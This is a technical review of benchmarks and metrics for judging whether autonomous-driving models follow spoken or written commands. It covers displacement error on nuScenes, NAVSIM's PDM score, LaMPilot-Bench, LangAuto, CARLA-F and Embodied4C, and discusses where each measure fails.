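Researchers doubted displacement scores on nuScenes before anyone used them to test commands. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, without camera or lidar data. Its inputs were the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a code for left, right or straight on. Its average error over three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, one of the best camera-based planners of the time.

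The direction code was derived from the recorded path that AD-MLP had to predict. If the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds, the code was "turn left". The code is in effect a very simple hindsight command. Adding it reduced the error of AD-MLP, which had no input showing the street, from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the recent path because they thought it might reveal too much about the path to be predicted. They named their version Ego-MLP and scored all the planners with the same code. They also measured how often a predicted path crossed the edge of the road.

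| Planner | Camera images | Average error | Crossed the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | None | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | None | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank | 0.46 m | 3.71% |

Blanking VAD's images stopped it from detecting anything, but its displacement error rose by only 9 centimetres. Setting its speed input to zero raised the error to 6.16 metres. VAD had learned to plan mostly from the car's own motion, which works on nuScenes because 73.9% of the data is straight driving. UniAD had a larger displacement error than Ego-MLP but left the road about half as often, so the two measures rank the two models differently.

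doScenes uses the same recordings, so its tests have the same weakness unless researchers select scenes where the car's motion doesn't already determine the path. Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer did this to some extent by leaving out commands that asked for no change. Even so, a command to turn often comes when the car has already slowed down and begun to steer.

### Close to the human but driving badly

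Displacement scores are also a poor measure of how well a model drives in general, apart from whether it follows commands. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested a wider range of simulated towns and manoeuvres and found an even weaker relationship between prediction error and driving performance. In their example, a car merging left or right on a motorway can have the same L2 error either way, even if one path hits a car in the next lane.

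In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, which gives an open-loop score based mainly on displacement and a closed-loop score for simulated driving, both out of 100. They found that one planner could beat another on one score and lose to it on the other. IDM, a rule-based planner that keeps to its lane and follows the car in front, scored 38 in open loop and about 76 in closed loop. PDM-Open, a small network trained to predict the human's path, scored 86 in open loop and about 52 in closed loop. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human and drove safely, but its open-loop score was low. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane and scored well in open loop, but it drifted off the road in simulation as its small errors added up.

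More recent models show the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran a planner called VaVAM in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings. In drives that ended in a collision, its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human's path, compared with 2.0 metres in drives it completed. The scenes could explain part of this difference, since a car in slow, crowded traffic has less room to stray and more to hit. But the researchers also smoothed the middle of each plan while keeping its endpoint, which changed ADE by only 3 centimetres and raised VaVAM's driving score from 23.1 to 39.6. Smoothing UniAD's plans made ADE slightly worse but raised its driving score from 27.8 to 37.3.

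### Scoring the drive instead of the distance

NAVSIM replaced distance from the human's path with a score for what would happen if the car drove its plan for four seconds. The original version calculates the PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner, as follows:

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms are progress along the route (EP), keeping a safe time gap to other road users (TTC) and comfort (C). Every term lies between 0 and 1, and causing a crash with another car makes the whole score zero regardless of the other terms.

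NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes, where keeping the same speed and heading would score above 0.8. On the remaining scenes, a network like Ego-MLP scored 65.6 out of 100, compared with about 84 for the planners with cameras and 94.8 for the human, so ignoring the road no longer gives competitive results. NAVSIM's score, PDMS, also predicts driving performance better than L2 error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared planners' rankings on different tests and found no significant correlation between L2 error and driving score in the CARLA simulator (−0.36, where a perfect relationship would be −1). It found a correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, although with only eight planners.

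A second version of NAVSIM adds scoring terms such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. It also tests the planner again from artificial views that depend on where its first plan led. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this two-stage score correlates strongly with closed-loop results. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, considers the original NAVSIM open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures, because the planner gets no feedback after its single plan.

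Under NAVSIM's score, the planner that changed lanes promptly in the lane-change example would no longer lose points for moving before the human did. But the planner that ignored the command could score just as well, because the formula doesn't take into account what the passenger said. NAVSIM gives planners a direction of left, right or straight on, and its score measures progress along the route but not whether the car changed lanes on request. The score therefore lacks even the indirect link to the command that comparing paths with the human's provides.

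The Rater Feedback Score, from Xu and colleagues, compares a predicted path with their three expert-rated reference paths for each scene, each scored out of 10. A prediction gets a reference path's full score if it is within a set tolerance of that path at three and five seconds, and loses points quickly outside that tolerance. At higher speeds, the tolerance at five seconds is 1.8 metres to the side and 7.2 metres along the road, so the slow planner in the example would lose no points.

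If the human's path is the only reference and is rated 10, the planner that ignores the command would score about 5.6, still higher than the 5.0 for the planner that changes lanes promptly. Adding a prompt lane change as another reference rated 10 would raise that planner's score to 10. But Xu and colleagues' experts rate paths on safety, legality, reaction time, braking and efficiency, so they could also rate staying in lane highly. The score would test whether a planner followed the command only if the experts knew the passenger's command when they rated each path.

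Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between their score and ADE across 19 entries to their challenge. One entry, WayNet, had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 metres, but a much lower expert-based score than most.

### What displacement scores are still good for

Displacement scores are good at exposing gross failures, such as OpenEMMA's paths that ended far outside the scene. They may also be more useful on harder scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested planners on more varied driving than nuScenes offers and found that AD-MLP, which did so well on nuScenes, had both the largest L2 error and the worst driving score. The paper concludes that open-loop errors can still be informative if the scenes are difficult enough, but that closed-loop tests remain essential.

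Displacement error is most useful for testing whether a model follows commands when different commands are compared in the same scenes. If the correct command lowers ADE and an unrelated one doesn't, the model has used something in the command's wording. The result is more convincing if the reversed command raises ADE, and if the correct command mainly reduces error across the road for a lane change or along it for a stop. An improvement over no command is much weaker evidence, because any extra text might have the same effect.

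The manoeuvre also has to happen before the prediction ends. The doPlan comparison averages ADE over all 4,315 commands, but only about 210 of the matched manoeuvres began within five seconds. Reporting results for the four conditions on those manoeuvres alone would be a much fairer test of whether the models used the commands, and it would need no new data.

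## How does LaMPilot test programs written from commands?

*LaMPilot* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced a driving method of the same name, in which a language model responds to each command by writing a short computer program, and a benchmark called LaMPilot-Bench. Each scenario in the benchmark has a programmed goal, such as being in the right-hand lane and pointing along it, so scoring a command doesn't require a recorded path. A run succeeds only if the car reaches that goal.

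### From a command to a program

The language model receives three pieces of text: the documentation for a set of driving functions (A), the passenger's command (I) and a description of the scene (C). It returns its reasoning (R) and a program in Python (P):

[R, P] = ℓ([A, I, C])

Here ℓ is the language model. The program it writes can call functions that report the car's own state, find lanes and other vehicles, plan a route or control the car. Conventional driving software implements each function, so the program can start a lane change, for example, but never sets the steering angle itself.

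Ma and colleagues chose this design because language models are too slow to avoid a collision by themselves. The model writes the program once, and the program runs as fast as the simulator. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can wait for a gap in the traffic without calling the model again. If the program stops with an error, the car switches to a default autopilot.

### An overtaking command, step by step

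One example command is "Go around the car in front of you using the right lane." According to the scene description, the car is travelling at 31.1 m/s (112 km/h) in the left of two lanes, and the car ahead is 44.9 metres away at the same speed. The language model's program does the following:

1. It looks up the lane to the right and the vehicle in front. If either is missing, it tells the passenger and ends.
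2. It checks whether the right lane is safe to enter. Until it is, the program hands control to the autopilot for one step at a time and then checks again.
3. It sets the right lane as the target.
4. While the other car is still ahead, it sets the target speed to 1.5 times that car's speed.
5. Once the car has passed the other one, it ends.

The benchmark's evaluator program then checks whether the car has reached the scenario's goal. If it checked only whether the car had got ahead of the other vehicle, a car on a three-lane motorway could overtake on the left and pass the test, even though the passenger had asked for the right lane. The scenario in this example has no lane to the left.

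The program's target speed is 1.5 × 31.1 = 46.7 m/s, or 168 km/h. The benchmark's metrics don't account for the speed limit, and finishing sooner earns points.

### What the commands ask for

| Type of command | Scenarios | What the passenger wants |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 1,500 | To turn or go straight on at an intersection |
| Distance | 1,200 | A different gap to the car in front |
| Speed | 1,200 | A different speed |
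| Lane change | 400 | To move one lane left or right |
| Overtaking | 400 | To pass the car in front |
| Pulling over | 200 | To stop at the side of the road |

LaMPilot has 4,900 scenarios, 3,400 on highways and 1,500 at intersections, and 500 of the total form the test set. The scenarios are "semi-human-annotated", meaning that people wrote only the commands. They vary in the car's starting position and speed, the number of other vehicles, and how those vehicles drive.

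The commands are 2 to 14 words long and average 7.6 words. Their wording varies, with "overtake", "bypass" and "surpass" all used for passing a car. Almost half are requests to change speed or following distance, which drivers can already do with adaptive cruise control buttons.

Reviewers sent back ambiguous commands, so LaMPilot-Bench avoids the disagreements over destinations in Talk2Car-Destination. This also means that a high score doesn't show that a model can handle a vague command.

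### How the benchmark scores a run

A run succeeds if the car reaches the goal within 60 seconds without a collision. Each successful run gets three scores out of 100.

**Time to collision (TTC)** is meant to measure how close the car came to hitting something. With p for position and v for velocity, the time for the car (0) and another vehicle (i) is:

τᵢ = −(p₀ − pᵢ) · (v₀ − vᵢ) / ‖v₀ − vᵢ‖²

The evaluator finds τmin, the smallest positive time to collision (TTC) over all vehicles and moments. The TTC score is 100 if τmin is above two seconds, 0 if it is zero or less, and max(0, 100 − 1/τmin) otherwise.

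**Speed variance (SV)** measures how steadily the car drove. It compares the standard deviation of the car's speed, σ₀, with a limit, σsafe, that Ma and colleagues set empirically:

σ₀ = √( (1/T) · Σₜ (‖v₀(t)‖ − μ₀)² )

SV = max(0, 100 · (1 − σ₀/σsafe))

Here μ₀ is the car's mean speed and T is the time it took to complete the command.

**Time efficiency (TE)** rewards finishing early:

TE = max(0, 100 · (1 − T/Tlimit))

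The score for a successful run is a weighted sum:

Score = 0.5 · TTC + 0.3 · SV + 0.2 · TE

The driving score for the whole test combines the success rate α, the mean score of the successful runs and the collision rate β:

Driving score = α · (mean Score) − 500 · β

The TTC score penalizes near-collisions too lightly. A car one second from hitting the vehicle in front loses only one point, and with a tenth of a second left it still scores 90. Cui and colleagues defend the formula by noting that the penalty grows steeply as the time approaches zero, but most of that growth comes too late to matter. The score falls to 50 only at 0.02 seconds, in which time a car at 31 m/s travels about 60 centimetres.

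The other problem is that the formula can penalise a safe overtake more than a near miss, because it gives the time until two vehicles are closest to each other, even if they won't touch. Suppose the car safely passes another in the next lane while driving 5 m/s faster. When it is 25 centimetres from drawing level, τ is 0.05 seconds and the TTC score is 80, though the cars are several metres apart sideways.

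SV also penalises speed changes that some commands require. A car that slows steadily from 30 m/s to a stop has a speed standard deviation of 8.7 m/s however gently it brakes, so a program that pulls over will usually lose points.

### A missed command and a crash in numbers

Suppose the passenger asks for a lane change. One car changes lanes in 12 seconds, with a TTC score of 100, an SV score of 90 and a TE score of 80. Another drives perfectly but stays in its lane for the full 60 seconds. A third changes lanes but hits another vehicle.

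| Run | Weighted sum of the three scores | What the run counts for | Effect on the driving score over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes lane safely | 93 | 93 | +0.93 |
| Drives perfectly but ignores the command | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes lane but crashes | Not used | 0, plus the collision penalty | −5 |

The car that ignored the command would have scored 80 points for its safe, smooth driving, but it scores zero because it missed the goal. This is LaMPilot's main advantage over displacement error and NAVSIM's score, under which a car that ignores its passenger can do well.

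A test of 100 runs, with 98 like the safe lane change, one missed command and one crash, would have a driving score of 0.98 × 93 − 0.01 × 500 = 86.1.

Even with a penalty of 500 for a crash, the scoring rewards considerable risk. Successful runs by the language models typically score about 72, so attempting a manoeuvre raises the expected driving score as long as the chance of a crash is below 72/(72 + 500), or 12.6%. The penalty would have to be about 72,000 to discourage any manoeuvre with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash.

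### Results from 2023

Ma and colleagues tested five language models in three ways. In the zero-shot test, the model received only the function documentation, the command, the scene description and a prompt to work through the task step by step. In the three-shot test, it also received the same three programs, written by a human programmer, for every command.

In the human-feedback test, a person commented on the model's programs and the model revised them. Programs that satisfied the person went into a library, from which the model could later retrieve code for similar commands. Each model practised on 100 scenarios outside the test set.

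| Model | Zero-shot: completed | Zero-shot: driving score | Three-shot: completed | Three-shot: driving score | Feedback: completed | Feedback: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.4% | 17.3 | 63.3% | 39.6 | 32.7% | 21.4 |
| PaLM 2 | 35.7% | 12.8 | 71.4% | 36.6 | 45.5% | 35.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40.8% | 27.8 | 83.7% | 41.2 | 80.9% | 54.2 |
| GPT-4 | 72.4% | 28.5 | 84.7% | 55.9 | 92.7% | 64.0 |
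| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.5% | 39.1 | 80.6% | 52.6 | 87.3% | 60.5 |

A licensed driver steering with the arrow keys completed 98.0% of the commands without a collision and scored 84.6. The rule-based planner IDM completed 20.4% without using the commands, so about one command in five matched what the car would have done anyway.

Llama 2's zero-shot results match IDM's completion rate, driving score and TTC score exactly, possibly because most of its programs stopped with errors and left the car to the autopilot. Providing three examples of working code tripled its completion rate, so much of its difficulty was probably in using the functions correctly.

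Human feedback improved the GPT models' driving scores. Compared with the three-shot test, however, it roughly halved Llama 2's completion rate and lowered PaLM 2's by 26 points, possibly because a weaker model fills its library with weaker programs.

The test set has 500 scenarios, but the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 500. The zero-shot and three-shot figures all match whole numbers out of 98, and the feedback figures match whole numbers out of 110. If those are the numbers of runs, GPT-4's three-shot completion rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its lead over GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance. The feedback test may also have used different scenarios from the other two.

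With 98 runs, each crash takes about five points off the driving score. GPT-4 gained 27.4 points from the three examples, about 15 of them from crashing once instead of four times. ChatGPT completed more commands than GPT-4 Turbo in the three-shot test but scored 11 points lower, because it crashed four times and GPT-4 Turbo only once.

The best reported driving score, 64.0 for GPT-4 with feedback, also doesn't match the formula, which gives about 61 from the published figures. GPT-4 would still rank first, but by less than a point.

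All published scores on LaMPilot-Bench seem to come from these 2023 models. The later review by Cui and colleagues repeats the same table. The scores are useful as a historical record and for comparing prompting methods, but a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### What the text, functions and traffic leave out

LaMPilot gives the model exact speeds and distances as text, so a failed run can't be the result of a misread image. But the model has no information about anything the description omits. Ma and colleagues list adding vision as future work, and camera-based simulator benchmarks test vision.

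The functions also limit what a passenger can ask for. They cover lanes, vehicles, routes and speed, which is enough for the six types of command but not for "park next to the man on the bench". The program in the overtaking example can notify the passenger that there is no right lane, but an explanation alone scores zero because every scenario has a driving goal.

Some of the driving skill comes from the ready-made functions rather than the language model. In the overtaking example, one of these functions checks whether the right lane is safe to enter. Ma and colleagues describe such checks as a fail-safe that works whatever the model writes. The results don't fully support this, since up to 4.1% of the language models' runs ended in a collision, while the two rule-based planners had none.

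The traffic is simple too. Ecosyste.ms' *highwayenv*, a listing of the simulator's software, describes it as "a minimalist environment for decision-making in autonomous driving". It is reasonable for testing whether a program overtakes when asked, but a crowded city street would be a much harder test of the same program.

### Writing code for harder roads

Cui and colleagues also tested the method in CARLA, on 26 routes with directions in natural language. The language model again received a text description, drawn from the simulator's internal data. The driving score here is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, so it isn't comparable with LaMPilot-Bench's. The model scored 0 without examples, 17.3 with three, and 65.4 with 50 programs saved after human feedback. Two planners trained by reinforcement learning, which also had access to the simulator's internal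 data, scored 63.4 and 68.1.

In one failure, the passenger says the car can start driving, but a stationary vehicle is 6.8 metres ahead. The program looks plausible, but it stops the car only if that vehicle is within five metres, so the car sets off at up to the speed limit. Cui and colleagues blame the delay in language-model reasoning, which makes it impractical to consult the model at every moment. But the code was also at fault, because it could have kept checking the distance without consulting the model, as the overtaking program does.

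*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* tests the same idea in nuPlan's more realistic simulator. Its benchmark, POINT, has 1,050 conversational commands that don't name the manoeuvre, such as "I feel unsafe". A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes a script that switches between five planners for keeping lane, changing left, changing right, accelerating and braking. The script can wait for a condition, such as a gap of more than 20 metres, before switching.

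The researchers consider text too coarse for controlling a car because it loses details such as the shape of the road. The running script therefore uses live data on the surroundings, and the planners use detailed maps.

With the language model DeepSeek-V3, this system carried out 84% of the commands. A rival method that queried the same model every second carried out 51%, partly because it made unnecessary lane changes. This is some evidence that writing a program once works better than querying the model repeatedly, although the researchers adapted the rival method themselves. The lane-keeping planner alone carried out 17% of the commands, close to IDM's 20.4% on LaMPilot-Bench, so both benchmarks include a similar share of commands that a car can satisfy by driving normally.

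Other researchers have a language model write the driving rules. In *ADRD* (2025), one component describes a driving tactic in words, another turns it into a Python function, and a third suggests improvements to the code.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) is the closest test to LaMPilot that uses current models, but the models don't write programs. Four general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre cone course by repeatedly setting its steering and speed. The car could keep moving while a model was processing, so a slow response could put it off course. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, after almost five minutes of driving. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45% of the course, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get past the first corner.

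These results can't replace new LaMPilot-Bench scores, because the models had to interpret camera images and steer the car themselves, whereas LaMPilot gives them a written description of the scene and ready-made functions for changing lanes. A model that can't get round the cones might still write a good overtaking program.

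## What do closed-loop tests add?

Closed-loop tests show whether a car completes a manoeuvre when its earlier mistakes change what it sees next. LaMPilot-Bench is closed-loop, but its models read text descriptions of the traffic and leave the steering to ready-made functions. Models that steer from camera images can go wrong in many more ways. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SimLingo* that there was no evidence that open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving. In a later test, their model succeeded on 83% of lane-change commands in open loop and on none in closed loop.

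### Drift, traffic and finishing the manoeuvre

Suppose a planner's path drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test with a three-second horizon, the error never exceeds 30 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the drift continues. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on each side, so it would cross the line within nine seconds unless the planner steered back.

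Recordings of good driving rarely show anyone steering back from a bad position. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bench2Drive-VL* that tests built on expert drives can't assess how a model responds to unusual situations its own actions created. In their benchmark, a model answers questions while it drives in CARLA, and a program works out the correct answers even if the car has left the road.

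Closed-loop tests can also let other traffic react to the model. In a recording, a van that braked to let the human driver merge will brake at the same moment however late the model plans to merge, whereas in closed loop the gap may have closed by then. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests whether the open-loop skills of vision-language models transfer to 100 CARLA scenarios, including merging, yielding and roundabouts, with a separate traffic simulator controlling the other vehicles. Its score combines route completion, safety and efficiency, so it doesn't separately measure whether the car obeyed a command.

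A lane change takes several seconds, and a model replans many times during it. If the command is to move left, the model has to keep planning towards the left lane when the car is halfway over the line, and then recognise that the command is complete. An open-loop test that scores one plan from the starting lane does not test either ability.

### LangAuto

LangAuto, the benchmark released with LMDrive, tests closed-loop driving under language instructions. Shao and colleagues call it the first to do so, although Sriram and colleagues had a car follow routes described in words in CARLA four years earlier. LangAuto's routes run through CARLA's eight public towns in 16 combinations of weather and light. It directs the car only with text, instead of the target points or direction codes that most CARLA benchmarks use. A program issues each new command when the car reaches the right place.

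The 56 command types cover following the road, changing lanes, turning, and a few other actions such as "slow down now". They also include warnings, called notices, such as "watch for walkers up front". ChatGPT wrote eight wordings for each type.

The main track has three versions with different route lengths. The results below are for the best of six versions of LMDrive, which differ in their language model.

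| Version | Route length | Average commands per route | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangAuto | Over 500 m | 20.3 | 46.5% | 0.81 | 36.2 |
| LangAuto-Short | 150–500 m | 10.8 | 60.0% | 0.84 | 50.6 |
| LangAuto-Tiny | Under 150 m | 5.1 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 66.5 |

On the long routes, a new command arrives about every 31 metres, or every four seconds at 30 km/h. That rate is closer to a navigation app with frequent prompts than to a passenger giving directions.

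A simple calculation shows how failures build up over a route. Suppose the car gets through the stretch after each command with probability p, and its first failure ends the run. On a route with n equal stretches, the average share completed is:

(1/n) · (p + p² + … + pⁿ)

With p = 0.92, the car would on average complete 47% of a route with 20 commands, 63% of one with 11, and 78% of one with 5. These figures are close to LMDrive's actual results, so a roughly constant failure rate of 8% per stretch could explain most of the difference between the three versions. Some of the failures may not be missed commands, since a run also ends if the car gets stuck. A 92% success rate would look excellent in a test of single commands, but the car would reach the end of a 20-command route only 19% of the time.

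One of LangAuto's two other tracks, Notice, adds warnings when something dangerous happens. The warnings reduced LMDrive's collisions with vehicles from 0.33 to 0.17 per kilometre and its red-light violations from 0.92 to 0.50, which is good evidence that the words affected the driving. However, the simulator has data on every hazard, so the warnings also gave the car information that its own cameras might have missed.

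LMDrive's driving score fell from 36.2 to 34.0 on LangAuto's Sequential track, which merges some consecutive commands into one longer command. The drop is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the track merges only 10% of the commands, so the average could hide a larger effect on those commands. LangAuto also occasionally issues misleading commands, which the car should reject.

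### Scoring one route

LangAuto takes its scoring from CARLA's public leaderboard. For each route:

driving score = R · Πⱼ pⱼ^nⱼ

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and pⱼ is the penalty for each one. *SimLingo* lists the penalties for version 2.0 of the leaderboard: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for ignoring a stop sign. The run ends if the car strays too far from the route (more than 30 metres in version 2.0).

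The table applies these rules to a 600-metre route.

| What the car does | Completed | Penalties | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every command but runs two red lights | 100% | 0.70 × 0.70 | 49 |
| Goes straight on at a left turn after 300 m | About 50% | None | About 50 |
| Goes straight on at a left turn after 540 m | About 90% | None | About 90 |
| Ignores "switch to left lane" but stays near the route | 100% | None | 100 |
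| Follows every command but hits a car near the end | 100% | 0.60 | 60 |

The score drops when the car misses a turn, while ADE and NAVSIM's score may not. But the penalty depends on how much of the route is left, so the same wrong turn loses 50 points in one place and 10 in another. A missed lane change may lose no points, because the next lane is only about 3.5 metres away. The formula also has no term for whether the car slowed down when asked.

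A car that drives 75% of the route without an infraction and then stops scores 75, more than a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle. On the leaderboard's much longer routes, Renz and colleagues had an early version of their model stop after about two kilometres because driving further could have lowered its score.

Jia and colleagues criticise LangAuto for concentrating on the planned path without examining whether the model understands the scene. A bigger problem for measuring command following is that Shao and colleagues don't report a run with the commands removed, so it's unclear how much of each route LMDrive could have completed by following the road.

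### Action Dreaming

Renz and colleagues built a test called Action Dreaming because hindsight commands let a model ignore language when the images are enough to predict the path. They took saved moments from simulated drives by an expert, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data. For each moment, they calculated other paths the car could have taken and gave each one a matching command. The same image might come with "go faster now" in one case and "shift one lane to the right" in another.

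The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Some commands would take the car onto the pavement or into a traffic cone, so the model plans a path but never drives it. A separate mode tests whether the model rejects such commands.

| Command | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Slow down or speed up | The planned speeds fall or rise more steeply than a threshold, set at 5% of the current speed |
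| Reach a given speed | The final planned speed is within 20% of the requested speed, or of the speed the reference path reaches |
| Change lane | The planned path ends closer to the end of the reference lane change than to where the expert went |
| Drive towards an object | The planned path is closer to the reference path than to the expert's; if those two nearly coincide, it must be within 1 m of the reference on average and within 30% of its speed |

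A strength of the lane-change rule is that a model fails if it ignores the command and drives exactly like the expert. A model that ignores the command can still pass the rule for slowing down if it happens to be slowing for a red light.

The lane-change rule also accepts incomplete lane changes. If the next lane is 3.5 metres to the left, a path that ends 1.8 metres to the left passes, though the car would be straddling the line. SimLingo's 83% is therefore the share of lane-change commands for which its planned path went more than about halfway to the next lane.

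SimLingo was one of the best driving models in CARLA when it was released. It scored 85.07 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, and completed 67.27% of them without an infraction.

### From 83% to zero

*SafeDriveVLA* introduced CARLA-F, a closed-loop test with 210 routes, and ran SimLingo on it. Each route starts with a command to reach a certain speed, followed by one or more manoeuvres. For the language test, the researchers withheld the usual direction codes and target points, so the car had only the command to navigate by. They also removed all other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and forced every traffic light to green, so caution can't explain a delay or failure in following a command.

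The main measure is the navigation compliance rate, the share of manoeuvres that pass these checks:

- **Changing lane or following the road.** The program looks at the last fifth of the stretch before the next command. The lane in which the car spent most of that time must be the correct one.
- **Turning or going straight on.** The car must finish within 15 metres of the end of the correct stretch. This is enough to identify the right branch of a junction but not the right lane.

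Once a car fails a manoeuvre, every later one on that route also counts as failed, because the car is no longer where it should be for the next command. Speed error is the difference between the requested speed and the car's actual speed at the end of the opening stretch. The average excludes routes where the car doesn't reach that point.

| Model | Input | Turn left | Turn right | Straight on | Lane change left | Lane change right | Follow road | All manoeuvres | Speed error |
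|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | Direction code | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 86.2% | 87.8% | – |
| SimLingo | Direction code | 100% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 82.8% | 73.6% | – |
| SimLingo | Words | 83.6% | 80.4% | 45.9% | 0% | 0% | 63.8% | 52.4% | 1.44 m/s |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise the command | Words | 89.1% | 82.3% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 1.31 m/s |
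| SafeDriveVLA | Words | 92.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% | 63.6% | 72.4% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 4.28 m/s |

The percentages match 311 manoeuvres, including 62 lane changes, so bad luck can't explain SimLingo's score of zero on lane changes. The rule that fails the rest of a route probably can't explain it either. The routes average only one and a half manoeuvres, and SimLingo passed about two thirds of the manoeuvres other than lane changes, so it should have had a fair attempt at many of the lane changes.

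But the fall from 83% to zero reflects other differences between the tests as well as the effect of closing the loop. CARLA-F requires the car to settle in the new lane, while Action Dreaming accepts a plan that gets just over halfway there. In Action Dreaming, SimLingo received a direction code or target points along with the command. The towns and the wording of the commands also differ.

SimLingo's training may explain part of the failure. When Renz and colleagues generated lane changes for Action Dreaming, they left out moments when the car was already changing lanes, so the model may not have learned how to continue once it was halfway across. The model can complete a lane change, though. In one closed-loop example in *SimLingo*, the command "turn left" makes the car move into the left lane and stay there. SimLingo rarely changed lanes even when it received a direction code, so wording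 isn't the whole problem.

A cleaner comparison would run both tests on the CARLA-F routes, scoring SimLingo's plan when each command is given and then the drive that follows. If the plans were good but the drives failed, the closed loop would account for the difference.

SafeDriveVLA, the paper's proposed model, did much better, with a compliance rate of 83.0%. Before it acts, one of its components predicts how the scene would develop if the car carried out the manoeuvre immediately. Without that component, the rate was 59.8%. However, the system chooses which manoeuvre to predict by matching words in the command against a list, so "turn left" selects a left turn. CARLA-F also takes its commands from fixed sets of paraphrases. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can perform six kinds of manoeuvre on request, but weaker evidence that it understands unfamiliar wording.

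SafeDriveVLA also had the largest speed error, 4.28 m/s or about 15 km/h. A basic version already had an error of 2.62 m/s. Adding a component that makes the car more cautious raised it to 4.05 m/s, and adding the predictions, which don't account for the requested speed, raised it to 4.28 m/s.

Training the basic version on five times as much data improved its driving under unsafe commands but reduced its compliance on CARLA-F from 65.3% to 55.1%. This suggests that extra examples of ordinary driving can teach a model to drive more safely without teaching it to do what the passenger asks.

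Good driving scores didn't predict compliance either. With direction codes, SimLingo scored 86.08 on Bench2Drive and ORION scored 77.74, but ORION carried out 87.8% of the manoeuvres in CARLA-F and SimLingo 73.6%. You et al. likewise conclude that driving scores can substantially overstate how well a model follows language.

### Finding out why a model failed

A car that misses a turn may have misunderstood the junction or just steered badly. Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Drive4C*, tried to separate such causes by asking models questions about a scene and then giving them driving tasks in words. They tested four kinds of understanding, which a later benchmark by many of the same researchers, *Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025), defines as follows:

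- **Semantic:** what things are and what state they are in, such as a red traffic light.
- **Spatial:** where things are, how far away they are and how they relate to each other.
- **Temporal:** how the scene changes over shorter and longer periods.
- **Physical:** how things can move and what limits them, such as the grip of a wet road.

In Drive4C, models did well at semantic understanding and at anticipating what would happen next, but struggled with spatial, temporal and physical understanding. Such a model might recognise a junction but misjudge when to start turning.

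Embodied4C covers drones and robot arms as well as cars. While it asks its questions, a separate program drives the car, so every model answers about the same views and a poor driver isn't at a disadvantage. The model then drives by itself, with one attempt at each task. It gets 100 points for meeting all the conditions. On a more complex task, a failed attempt still earns up to 50 points for getting closer to the target:

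score = 50 · max(0, (d₀ − d) / d₀)

Here d₀ is the starting distance and d is the final distance. A car that starts 80 metres from its target and stops 8 metres short scores 45. The score distinguishes a car that nearly reached its target from one that never moved, but a car can also get closer without following the command if the target lies ahead.

Embodied4C found that spatial and temporal reasoning were the main weaknesses of the models it tested. Its scoring may exaggerate these weaknesses. Questions with numerical answers are likely to be about distance, time or speed rather than what an object is, and according to the published formula, a numerical answer scores zero if it is off by 1% or more. If a parked car is 20 metres away, an estimate of 20.1 metres scores 50 and one of 20.2 metres scores zero, though no human driver could judge the distance that precisely.

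Renz and colleagues point out that a model can identify a red light in its answer and still accelerate. Comparing its answers with its driving on the same scene would therefore be more informative than comparing average scores for each.

### The price of simulation

CARLA's images are computer graphics, so a model trained on them may not work well with real camera images. SafeDriveVLA also presents a test built from real NAVSIM images but doesn't run its own model on it, partly because that model was trained only in CARLA.

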